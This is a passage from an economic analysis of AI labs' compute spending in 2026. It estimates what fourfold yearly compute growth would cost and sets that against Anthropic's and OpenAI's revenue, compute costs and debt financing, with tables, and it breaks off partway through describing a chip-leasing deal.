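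OpenAI's commitments are harder to measure because it has not published a prospectus. CNA describes OpenAI's Stargate project as a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. That figure covers planned investment by several companies, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has cloud deals with Google, from 2025, and Amazon, from February 2026, but doesn't give the amounts.

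OpenAI also plans to build a 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia that should open in 2028. It would lead the design and financing itself, hoping to build faster and at lower cost. The data centre would be less than 5% of the 70 gigawatts that Patel expects the world to add that year, so even very large projects change the labs' share only slightly.

### What could stop the labs from outbidding others

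Large owners may keep their compute. Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, yet it is renting from SpaceX. According to News Ghana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*, use of Google's business AI product had grown faster than its data centres, and the company said it needed "bridge capacity". A company that pays $40 million per megawatt for more compute is unlikely to give up its own for $15 million.

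Google and Amazon have reasons to supply Anthropic, because both have invested in it and earn money by selling its models. But they also develop competing models, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that their interests may not fully match its own. They can honour existing contracts while keeping more of the next generation of chips for themselves.

Suppliers can also take part of what the labs earn. If SpaceX rents out compute for $40 million per megawatt, Nvidia has a reason to charge SpaceX more for chips, and memory makers have a reason to charge Nvidia more. Dwarkesh Patel argued that in a settled market the price of compute should approach what the best lab can earn from it. Dylan Patel expects memory makers to raise prices quickly and TSMC to raise them slowly. The labs could then spend much more without getting proportionally more compute, because factories take years to expand.

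Open-weight models set a minimum price for compute. A company can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download a free model such as Kimi, and sell access to it through an online marketplace. Patel says anyone can earn more than $10 million to $15 million per megawatt this way, and that this has already begun to push prices up. Developers of open models need compute too. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the start-up Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029.

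Better open models would hurt the labs by raising what other users can pay for compute and lowering what customers will pay for Claude or ChatGPT. Competition between the leading labs similarly hurts whichever is behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi thinks Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter partly because OpenAI's Astra was strong and users disliked several of Anthropic's models. He expected growth to recover after the release of Opus 5.5. A lab's revenue per megawatt can therefore change within months, even though its compute contracts last for years.

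The labs also earn less when they hold back their best models. In August 2026 Patel pointed out that OpenAI had not released Astra and had paused some of its training for two weeks. He also believed that Anthropic was withholding the next version of Mythos, its most capable model. If competitors catch up with the models a lab does sell, the lab has to lower its prices or lose customers. Suppose a lab needs half its revenue for other costs and profit. A fall in revenue from $50 million to $30 million per megawatt would cut the most it can pay for compute from $25 million to $15 million per megawatt, and it could no longer outbid many ordinary users.

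So far the labs have mostly delayed or restricted such models instead of withholding them permanently. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. Observer reports that on 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to organisations it had vetted, along with a more widely available version, Fable 5.2. Restrictions still reduce the number of paying customers, but the fall in Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar is poor evidence of their effect, because expensive short-term compute and stronger competitors can also explain it.

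Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a withheld model could still increase a lab's demand for compute if it helped researchers build the next one. The lab might then bid more for compute even as its revenue stalled, as long as investors covered the difference. Dylan Patel replied that OpenAI had not widely deployed Astra even among its own staff. A lab that also restricts a model internally loses both the revenue and the faster research that would justify a higher bid.

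## What fourfold growth would cost once the headroom is gone

Once the labs can no longer raise their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if the world's does too. Capital spending on AI would then have to roughly triple every year. If it started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, and by 2030 it would equal between a sixth and a quarter of what the world economy now produces in a year.

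### From compute growth to spending growth

New compute grows with both spending and price-performance, so the spending growth required is:

growth in capital spending = growth in new compute ÷ growth in price-performance

If price-performance improves by 30% to 50% a year, about the range of Epoch AI's estimates, fourfold growth in compute requires spending to multiply by 2.7 (4 ÷ 1.5) to 3.1 (4 ÷ 1.3) each year. The table applies these multipliers to a starting point of $1 trillion in 2027. The percentages are shares of current world output, assumed to be $115 trillion, which is consistent with Epoch AI's description of $1 trillion as "almost 1%" of the total.

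| Yearly growth in new compute | Spending multiplier | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 2.7–3.1 | $2.7–3.1 trillion (2–3%) | $7–9 trillion (6–8%) | $19–29 trillion (16–25%) |
| Threefold | 2.0–2.3 | $2.0–2.3 trillion (2%) | $4–5 trillion (3–5%) | $8–12 trillion (7–11%) |
| Twofold | 1.3–1.5 | $1.3–1.5 trillion (1%) | $1.8–2.4 trillion (2%) | $2.4–3.6 trillion (2–3%) |
| 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold | 1 (flat spending) | $1 trillion (1%) | $1 trillion (1%) | $1 trillion (1%) |

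This is arithmetic about what each growth rate would require, not a forecast of what companies will spend.

While the labs can still raise their share of total compute by a third each year, their own compute can grow fourfold when the total grows only threefold, so the threefold row gives the cost. On these figures, losing the headroom would add $11 trillion to $17 trillion to the cost for 2030 alone.

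The first year of fourfold growth would cost more than the table shows, because the world's stock of compute will probably have been growing more slowly until then. Suppose the stock grows 2.5-fold in 2027, from 40 units to 100. Quadrupling it in 2028 would mean adding 300 units, five times the 60 added in 2027. Spending would have to rise 3.3-fold to 3.8-fold that year, then 2.7-fold to 3.1-fold in each later year of fourfold growth.

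Even with flat spending, the world's stock of compute would grow 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold in 2028 on the earlier projections of chip sales, and by the end of 2030 it would be about four to five times its 2027 size. These figures don't subtract chips that wear out or become obsolete. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses a depreciation rate of 25% a year for AI capital. If a quarter of the stock dropped out each year, it would still grow about threefold to fourfold over the three years.

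Investors expect something close to the flat row. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) reports a consensus that hyperscalers will spend roughly 3% of US GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, which would mean their spending grows no faster than the economy.

### If spending in 2027 is higher than $1 trillion

One trillion dollars now looks low as a starting point. In the third quarter of 2026, the five largest hyperscalers were spending at an annual rate of $920 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the same five will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, and other companies will add to that. Dylan Patel puts all AI capital spending that year at about $2 trillion in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*.

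If spending starts from $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, every figure in the table doubles. Fourfold growth would cost $5 trillion to $6 trillion in 2028, $14 trillion to $19 trillion in 2029 and $38 trillion to $58 trillion in 2030. The 2030 range is a third to a half of current world output. But spending that nearly triples each year doubles in about eight months, so if there is a limit to what the economy can spend, the higher starting point means reaching it only about eight months sooner. By then, the world would also have the additional compute bought with the extra trillion dollars.

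Dylan Patel's own forecast is far below fourfold growth. He expects spending of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2028, 1.5 to 2 times his figure for 2027. His firm models total capital spending of about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, while fourfold growth from $2 trillion would cost $22 trillion to $27 trillion from 2027 to 2029 alone.

### Comparison with earlier investment booms

Economists usually compare investment booms by their share of national output. Understanding AI (2026) calculates that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending rose from 1.33% of US GDP in 2025 to 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. Some of this money goes to sites abroad.

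The last two rows of the table below apply the fourfold path that starts at $1 trillion to the United States. They take 70% of world spending, since the country has a little over 70% of the world's AI compute, and divide it by the $32.4 trillion that Wachter and Wachter project for US GDP in 2027.

| Investment | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Telecoms and fibre, peak around 2000 | 1–1.5% |
| Five largest hyperscalers, first nine months of 2026 | 2.3% |
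| Five largest hyperscalers, 2027 (estimates) | 3.1–3.4% |
| Railways, 19th-century peak | about 6% |
| Housing, peak in 2005 | 6.6% |
| AI in the United States with fourfold growth, 2028 | 6–7% |
| AI in the United States with fourfold growth, 2029 | 15–20% |

AI investment has passed the peak of telecoms investment in the broadband boom. Estimates of that peak differ by half a percentage point, but even the highest, from Wachter and Wachter, is well below the hyperscalers' share in 2026.

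The railway figure is less reliable. Advisor Perspectives (2025) takes it from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, and the venture investor Tunguz (2025) uses the same number. Both sources are market commentaries, not historical studies. Wachter and Wachter consider the railways the closest parallel, but they measure them in miles of track. American track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, an average of 7.5% a year. The railway boom was very large, but it lasted for decades, and the network never grew nearly as fast as AI compute.

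Apricitas Economics judges that AI investment is already far above the peaks of the electricity, broadband and interstate highway build-outs, relative to the size of the economy. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, counts the electrification boom of the late 1920s among several booms that ended in recession. It argues that in each case a real technological advance attracted more capital than its commercial returns could justify.

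Some booms outside the United States were larger. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, January 2026) concluded that the rise in AI investment was "not particularly large by historical standards". It put the rise at around 1% of US GDP, half the size of the rise in information technology investment during the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were both more than five times as large as the AI boom, relative to GDP. The paper's measure covers only US data centres and factories for computer equipment, and it ends in 2025. Hyperscaler spending has more than doubled since then, so the dotcom comparison is out of date, but the conclusion probably still holds for Japan and Australia.

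These cases suggest that a rich country can put 5% or 6% of its output into a single kind of investment. With fourfold growth, AI investment in the United States would reach that level in 2028 and two or three times that level in 2029. World spending on AI in 2029 would exceed the $5.7 trillion that Wachter and Wachter project for all private fixed investment in the United States in 2027, including housing, factories and machinery.

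The growth in spending would be even more unusual than its size. According to Slok, hyperscaler spending is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of US GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 points for housing in its fastest-growing years. Fourfold growth would add about four points in 2028 alone.

Spending could exceed past shares of GDP, because companies may invest more than the likely returns justify. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models firms racing for a few dominant positions, which together invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. Such a race could sustain spending growth for longer than revenue alone would support. In the model, it also makes a collapse more likely and more severe.

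### The cost of adding 100 gigawatts a year

Dwarkesh Patel calculated in the interview that adding 100 gigawatts of AI compute a year would cost $5 trillion a year at current prices, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Dylan Patel replied that this covers only the computing equipment, and that a growing industry also has to pay in advance for buildings and power plants. If the world adds 100 gigawatts this year, 150 next year and 200 the year after, it must construct next year's buildings now and order turbines for the following year. He estimated the total at $7 trillion to $10 trillion a year.

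The upper end looks too high for 2029, when he expects the world to add 90 to 100 gigawatts. His forecasts for 2027 and 2028 imply about $40 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt, apparently including advance construction. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would cost $4 trillion to $6 trillion. Using Epoch AI's costs of $26 billion per gigawatt for equipment and $12 billion for buildings, 100 gigawatts of equipment and 150 gigawatts of buildings would cost a similar $4.4 trillion, excluding any new power plants.

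If computing power per watt improves by 30% to 50% a year, fourfold growth would require annual additions to rise from 50 gigawatts in 2027 to around 130 to 150 in 2028 and 360 to 470 in 2029. Dylan Patel's estimate of lithography capacity allows for about 200 gigawatts a year by 2030, even if fabs made nothing but AI chips. Money alone therefore could not buy fourfold growth in 2029. Buyers would bid up the price of a limited number of chips, so each dollar would buy less compute than the table implies.

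Annual spending would be higher still because developers put up buildings before the chips arrive. With additions nearly tripling each year, they would pay for about three times as many buildings as they filled that year. On Epoch AI's figures, that would raise a year's spending from $38 billion to about $60 billion for each gigawatt of chips installed. Spending would start from this higher level, but once the faster pace was established, it would still grow by the same multiple each year.

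### What could change the multiplier

The multiplier depends on how much compute a dollar will buy. The next table shows how fast spending would have to grow to support fourfold growth in compute under different assumptions. The changes in margins and memory prices are spread evenly over three years, and the price-performance rates continue indefinitely.

| Assumption | Required growth in spending per year |
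|---|---|
| Price-performance improves by 30% to 50% a year | 2.7–3.1 |
| Chip sellers' gross margins fall from 75% to 50% | 2.4–2.8 |
| Chip sellers earn no gross margin | 2.3–2.6 |
| Memory prices double | 2.9–3.4 |
| Memory prices triple | 3.1–3.6 |
| Price-performance improves by 23% a year, as in 2024 | 3.3 |
| Price-performance improves by 66% a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval | 2.4 |
| Price-performance improves by 91% a year, as in 2025 | 2.1 |

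A gross margin is the share of a product's price left after the cost of making it. Suppose chips account for half of capital spending and sell at a gross margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's level in recent years. Of every $100 of capital spending, $50 goes to chips that cost $12.50 to make. If competition reduced the margin to 50%, those chips would sell for $25, and the same data centre would cost $75 instead of $100.

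Such a fall is possible because the largest buyers are looking for alternatives to Nvidia. OpenAI is designing its own chips, and Anthropic is buying Google's. But even if sellers eventually charged only the cost of production, the same data centre would still cost $62.50. Fourfold growth would use up that saving in five or six months, and after that, spending would have to grow as fast as before.

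High margins also mean the dollar totals overstate how much labour and material AI takes from the rest of the economy. In this example, chip sellers keep $37.50 of every $100 as gross profit. They spend part of it on research, but can return the rest to shareholders or invest it in more data centres.

For now, shortages make lower prices unlikely. BIS reports that demand for computing power is already pushing up electricity prices and other input costs. If memory prices doubled, the same equipment would cost 30% more, which would more than cancel the saving from the fall in chip margins to 50%. If they doubled in a single year, spending would have to rise 3.5-fold to 4-fold that year to keep compute growing fourfold. Memory prices, like margins, affect the multiplier only while they are changing, and they could fall again once new fabs open.

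Faster improvement in chip design would have a more lasting effect, because it could lower the cost of compute every year. But if price-performance kept improving at the 2025 rate, spending would still have to double every year to sustain fourfold growth. If spending grew only 70% a year, price-performance would have to improve by 135% a year. Epoch AI's past estimates already reflect changes in margins and memory prices, so these effects should not simply be added together.

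Fourfold growth looks much easier to achieve if it is measured in useful work instead of chips' rated speed. Capacity for agentic inference recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If that gap persisted, inference capacity could grow fourfold with spending rising only 50% to 75% a year, about the rate at which hyperscalers have been raising theirs. But much of the recent gain came from replacing Hopper chips with Blackwell, which suits this work unusually well. The next generation of chips would have to bring a similar improvement for the gap to persist, and training runs would not necessarily benefit as much.

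## Whether revenue can pay for it

A lab pays for compute partly out of what its customers pay and partly with money from investors and lenders:

compute bill = revenue × share of revenue spent on compute + outside money

If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year and rental prices fall as fast as price-performance improves, its compute bill grows 2.7-fold to 3.1-fold a year. Revenue must grow as fast unless the lab spends a larger share of it on compute or outside funding covers the difference. Spending a larger share helps only briefly. Raising the share from half to two-thirds covers a one-third increase in the bill, and a bill that triples every year grows that much in about three months.

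Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew faster than the required rate. Since then, growth appears to have slowed to slightly below that rate, and OpenAI still spends more on compute than it earns.

### Revenue from 2024 to late 2026

Most published revenue figures for the labs are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds its monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. The table's figures up to August 2026 come from the Epoch AI newsletter *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

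| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |
| End of October 2026 | about $131 billion | about 2.5-fold |

Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely even double it in a year. The last row adds Anthropic's $81 billion on 31 October (Mint, *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, 2026) to about $50 billion for OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier.

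The 2.5-fold rate covers only about three months. An error of $3 billion in OpenAI's October figure would change the rate to about 2.3 or 2.7. Anthropic's growth was also uneven. Its run rate reportedly rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, then by another $10 billion in October. The October rise fits Zvi's expectation that growth would recover after the release of Opus 5.5.

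Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from accounting. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), a person familiar with Anthropic's finances said that leaving out the cloud companies' cuts would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%. That would reduce its $65 billion to between $59 billion and $61 billion, still about $20 billion more than OpenAI's.

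OpenAI had claimed a much larger difference, $8 billion of a $30 billion run rate. The two estimates may describe different adjustments. If cloud companies made 30% of Anthropic's sales and kept a third of the money, subtracting their share would lower Anthropic's revenue by 10%. Counting only 20% of the cloud companies' sales, as OpenAI did when Microsoft sold its models, would lower it by 24%, or about $7 billion of $30 billion. The smaller adjustment is the right one for judging what Anthropic can afford, because Anthropic receives the rest of the money.

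### Compute costs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's prospectus gives firmer figures than these reported run rates, although its interim statements are unaudited (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The first-quarter figures below are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost | Cost as a share of revenue |
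|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | about 150% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | about 70% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

Over the year, Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold while its compute costs grew almost fivefold. But in the last quarter, compute costs rose by 77% and revenue by 47%. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to the $5 billion it spent on short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

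The higher price of short-term compute could explain the whole increase in compute's share of revenue. If this capacity cost two to three times the usual price, as SpaceX's did, it would have cost $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion under long contracts. Total compute costs would then have been 39% to 44% of revenue, less than in the second quarter. But Anthropic expects its use of short-term compute "to continue to increase in the near term", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), so its costs may stay high until cheaper capacity becomes available.

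Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 has little bearing on whether customers' payments can cover its compute. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly convertible notes. Investors can exchange these notes for shares, so the notes became more valuable as Anthropic did.

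Costs other than compute may take a smaller share of revenue as Anthropic grows. Excluding the donation charge, they came to about a third of revenue in the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the workforce grew by about 170% in a year while trailing 12-month revenue grew by about 1,200%. If revenue keeps growing faster than the workforce, Anthropic could spend more than half of its revenue on compute without making a loss.

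OpenAI is much further from covering its costs with revenue. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same quarter, so it spent about $21 billion to earn $10 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the current run rate, OpenAI will probably earn about $35 billion in revenue in 2026, well short of the $50 billion it expects to spend on compute.

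The two labs together had $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter. If OpenAI spent a quarter of its yearly compute budget in those three months, the two labs' compute cost about $22 billion, which left $5 billion for salaries, partner fees and everything else.

### How much revenue $1 trillion of equipment requires

Whoever owns the equipment has to recover its cost, plus a return, before it wears out or becomes obsolete. If the owner receives the same amount every year, the amount needed is:

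yearly payment = cost × return ÷ (1 − (1 + return)^−years)

For $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years and has to return 10% a year, this gives:

$1 trillion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−5) = $264 billion

The first payment of $264 billion covers a $100 billion return and repays $164 billion of the cost, which leaves $836 billion to recover. The return in the second year is then $84 billion, so more of that year's payment goes toward the cost, and the fifth payment recovers the last of it. If compute takes half of a lab's revenue, as it roughly did at Anthropic in the second quarter, customers have to spend twice the payment, or about $530 billion a year.

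The next table shows the yearly sales needed for each $1 trillion of equipment, with compute at half of revenue.

| Life of the equipment | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $730 billion | $800 billion | $880 billion |
| 5 years | $460 billion | $530 billion | $600 billion |
| 7 years | $350 billion | $410 billion | $480 billion |

The sales needed depend more on how long the equipment lasts than on the return. They rise by about half if chips become obsolete after three years instead of five, but by only 13% if the return rises from 10% to 15%. On Epoch AI's figures, about a third of a data centre's cost goes to buildings, land and utility works, which last longer than chips. If these last 20 years, the payment falls to $218 billion and the sales needed to about $435 billion. That payment is about $8 million a year per megawatt. Electricity, staff and the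 owner's profit could bring it to the $10 million to $15 million that Dylan Patel gives as the usual rent.

Two other assumptions make the requirement look too low. The formula ignores the time between paying for a data centre and opening it, and at a 10% return, each year of waiting adds 10% to the payment. It also assumes that a chip earns as much in its fifth year as in its first. If newer chips reduced its rental value by 30% a year, $1 trillion of equipment would have to earn about $450 billion in its first year. Rents rose in 2026, so owners have not yet faced such a fall.

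The roughly $1.2 trillion of hyperscaler spending in 2025 and 2026 would require about $640 billion of sales a year, assuming the assets last five years and earn a 10% return. Understanding AI cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that AI industry revenue reached a run rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier. That total may count some dollars twice, for example when a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic then pays Amazon. Exponential View's June estimate for generative AI, which removed double counting, was about $175 billion.

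AI revenue was therefore between about a quarter and half of the revenue that two years of hyperscaler spending would require. The real gap is smaller, because hyperscalers also use the equipment for search, shopping and advertising, and part of the 2026 spending is for sites that will open later. If revenue kept growing 4.2-fold a year, it would reach $640 billion within a year. But $1 trillion of spending in 2027 would raise the required revenue by $530 billion.

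### A burst from coding agents or repeated gains

You and Bye give two explanations for the growth in 2026. One is that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for everyday work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, growth will slow once most people who want such a tool have one. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI's revenue, which was $28 million in 2022. The company's run rate reached $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

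The other explanation is that each large improvement in AI opens a new market. Coding agents came after chatbots, and agents that can manage large projects or do other kinds of office work could come next. Each product's sales would eventually level off, but total revenue would keep growing quickly as long as new products arrived often enough.

The difference depends on how much growth comes from better models (progress) and how much from wider use of existing models (diffusion). Diffusion usually slows after a few years, while progress can keep creating new uses. You and Bye expect diffusion to keep revenue growing for a while even if models stop improving. If the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year and progress stops in August 2027, they think AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

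Anthropic's accounts indicate that most of its growth came from existing customers. Those who were already paying in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later. Total revenue grew 12-fold, so they contributed roughly 80% of the later revenue. Over nine months, revenue from customers who pay by usage rose by $24.2 billion, compared with $6.5 billion for subscriptions, according to Anews. Existing customers may have spent more because they gave better models more work, which is progress, or because more of their employees started using the models, which is diffusion.

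New large customers will become harder to find. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The number of Fortune 500 companies spending that much therefore cannot double, and further growth in revenue from the group has to come mainly from each company spending more.

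There is still room for wider use of existing agents. Understanding AI reports that in July 2026, only 17.3% of OpenAI's enterprise users used its coding agent, Codex, but Codex accounted for 63.3% of the tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) that enterprise users consumed. If every enterprise user used Codex as heavily as current users do, their total token use would grow about fourfold. The true potential is probably smaller, because the people with the most use for a coding agent tend to adopt it first. Revenue would also grow less than token use if prices fell. Wider use might support rapid growth for another year or so, but after that the labs would probably need new kinds of products.

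You and Bye also calculate how long growth could continue at this pace. Tripling every year means growing about tenfold every two years, so revenue of about $100 billion would reach $1 trillion in two years, $10 trillion in four and $100 trillion in six, which is close to the size of the world economy. They call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. Revenue and economic output also measure different things. If a bank pays for Claude and passes the cost on to its customers, the payment appears in both companies' revenue but only once in economic output.

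The calculation implies that either the labs' growth slows within about six years or AI transforms the whole economy. Revenue could triple annually for two or three more years without showing which will happen, since even $3 trillion would be less than 3% of current world output.

### Signs that demand is slowing

Revenue growth slowed during 2026. The two labs' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, from $30 billion to about $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again. At the August-to-October pace, the next doubling would take about nine months. You and Bye warn against reading too much into the earlier figures, because the exact dates and amounts are uncertain.

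Quarterly revenue is more encouraging. Anthropic's growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.6-fold a year, far more than a tripling compute bill would require. OpenAI grew at about the same rate in the third quarter before its run rate stalled in October and November. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

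Anthropic's growth probably slowed partly because some customers switched to OpenAI, as Understanding AI suggests. Such switching would not affect the combined total. It also cannot explain why OpenAI stalled in the autumn, although Anthropic's $10 billion gain in October may mean that customers were moving back.

Fewer new companies are signing up for AI services. The payments company Ramp tracks which of its about 85,000 business customers pay for them. In November, 45% paid for Anthropic's, barely more than in July, and the share paying for OpenAI's had been flat since the middle of 2025. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of companies, and its measure counts a company that spends $20 the same as one that spends $20 million. The measure is therefore good evidence that adoption is slowing among these companies but weak evidence about total spending. The number of Anthropic customers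 spending at least $100,000 a year rose eightfold in the first nine months of 2026.

Consumers bring in less revenue than ChatGPT's popularity would suggest. More than 1.2 billion people use it every week, about 50% more than a year earlier, but only around 100 million pay. Advertising could bring in money from the rest, but so far OpenAI's advertising sales have reached about $1 billion a year, or 2% of its revenue run rate.

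Prices are also falling. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have risen by $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. Lower prices can increase usage, but if usage doubles while prices halve, the lab needs more compute and has no more revenue to pay for it.

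If Anthropic is as short of compute as it says, supply limited its growth more than demand did. Its purchases of short-term capacity are evidence of a shortage, because a company with idle chips would not have made them. Its discounts are evidence against one, since a seller that cannot meet demand usually has no need to cut prices. But large customers could have had enough bargaining power to get discounts even during a shortage. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

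It is harder to tell how much customers profit from AI, because revenue is better evidence of what they hope to gain than of what they have gained. Companies that spend ten times as much as a year earlier presumably expect a benefit, and many have had time to cancel if they saw none. But some may be spending out of fear of falling behind competitors, and spending can rise quickly before anyone has measured the results.

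Forecasts of slower growth have been wrong before. Heninger and Kidd noted in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025) that OpenAI projected revenue of $100 billion to $125 billion in 2029, far below the $1.4 trillion it would earn if its growth at the time continued. Steady growth from its projected $12.7 billion in 2025 to the top of that range would have meant about $22 billion in 2026, but OpenAI will probably earn about $35 billion that year. Anthropic projected revenue of $12 billion for 2027 in its main case and $34.5 billion in its high case, but it earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

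### What different growth rates would pay for

By the time the headroom runs out, OpenAI and Anthropic would be using most of the world's new compute, and their customers would have to pay for most of it. The table starts from their combined run rate of $131 billion in October 2026. It assumes half of their revenue goes to equipment with a five-year life and a 10% return. The first row follows the path that You and Bye describe for a maturing industry.

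| Yearly growth in revenue | Run rate in October 2030 | Equipment that half of it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, 2-fold, 1.5-fold, then 1.25-fold | $1.5 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 2-fold every year | $2.1 trillion | $4 trillion |
| 2.5-fold every year | $5.1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 3-fold every year | $10.6 trillion | $20 trillion |

If global AI capital spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, it would total $4 trillion from 2027 to 2030, and the two labs could pay for that by doubling their revenue every year. Fourfold growth in new compute would cost $30 trillion to $43 trillion over the same period. Even if the labs tripled their revenue every year, they could pay for only about half to two-thirds of that, because capital spending starts far ahead of revenue. At October's run rate, half of the two labs' revenue could pay for only about $250 billion of equipment.

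Other AI companies would contribute some revenue, and Google and Meta can pay for equipment with money from advertising. These sources could make up much of the difference on the slower paths. On the fourfold path, they would have to support at least $10 trillion of equipment by 2030.

Growth far below these rates could still pay for the compute Anthropic has already ordered. Exponential View argues that Anthropic's revenue needs to grow by only about 2% a month through 2030 to cover its costs. Starting from an $81 billion run rate, that growth would bring in a total of about $580 billion by the end of 2030. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of its compute commitments before December 2030, which would leave roughly $32 billion a year for other costs. In the third quarter, those costs ran at about $22 billion a year, excluding the donation charge. The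 claim is plausible if other costs grow slowly, but revenue growth of 2% a month would leave little money for more compute.

Anthropic will probably order more computing capacity, and it has to pay for much of its capacity before earning anything from it. Goldman Sachs expects the company's revenue to rise sharply but, according to Mint, does not expect it to have money left after paying for operations and investments in any year before 2030.

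## Whether borrowing and outside capital can fill the gap

Lenders and shareholders have so far been willing to pay for much of the compute that AI companies can't yet afford from revenue. In 2026, lenders agreed to lend almost $100 billion for Anthropic's chips, and investors bought more than $100 billion of its shares. Funding on this scale can probably pay for most of what the labs have ordered for 2027. Fourfold growth without headroom would need more than $5 trillion of outside money in 2029 alone, and no deal so far shows that investors would supply that much.

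### Why builders need money before revenue arrives

A gigawatt of AI compute costs about $38 billion and takes around two years to build. At the usual rent of $10 billion to $15 billion a year, the owner needs two and a half to four years of rent to recover that cost, not counting electricity and staff.

Rent from old sites could eventually pay for new ones if a company built the same amount every year, but not if it tripled its construction every year. A company that built one gigawatt in the first year, three in the second and nine in the third would spend $342 billion on the last nine. The four already running would bring in $40 billion to $60 billion, less than a fifth of that cost.

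The rest has to come from the company's other businesses, bond buyers, private lenders, chip suppliers or shareholders. Dylan Patel's firm models $11 trillion of AI capital spending from 2024 to 2029, and expects companies to pay about $6 trillion of it from their own cash and borrow a little over $5 trillion.

### How Anthropic financed $34.5 billion of chips

Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders agreed to much of that debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

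The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. The deal works as follows.

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company set up only for this deal, borrows the money from funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, from Blackstone and from several banks.
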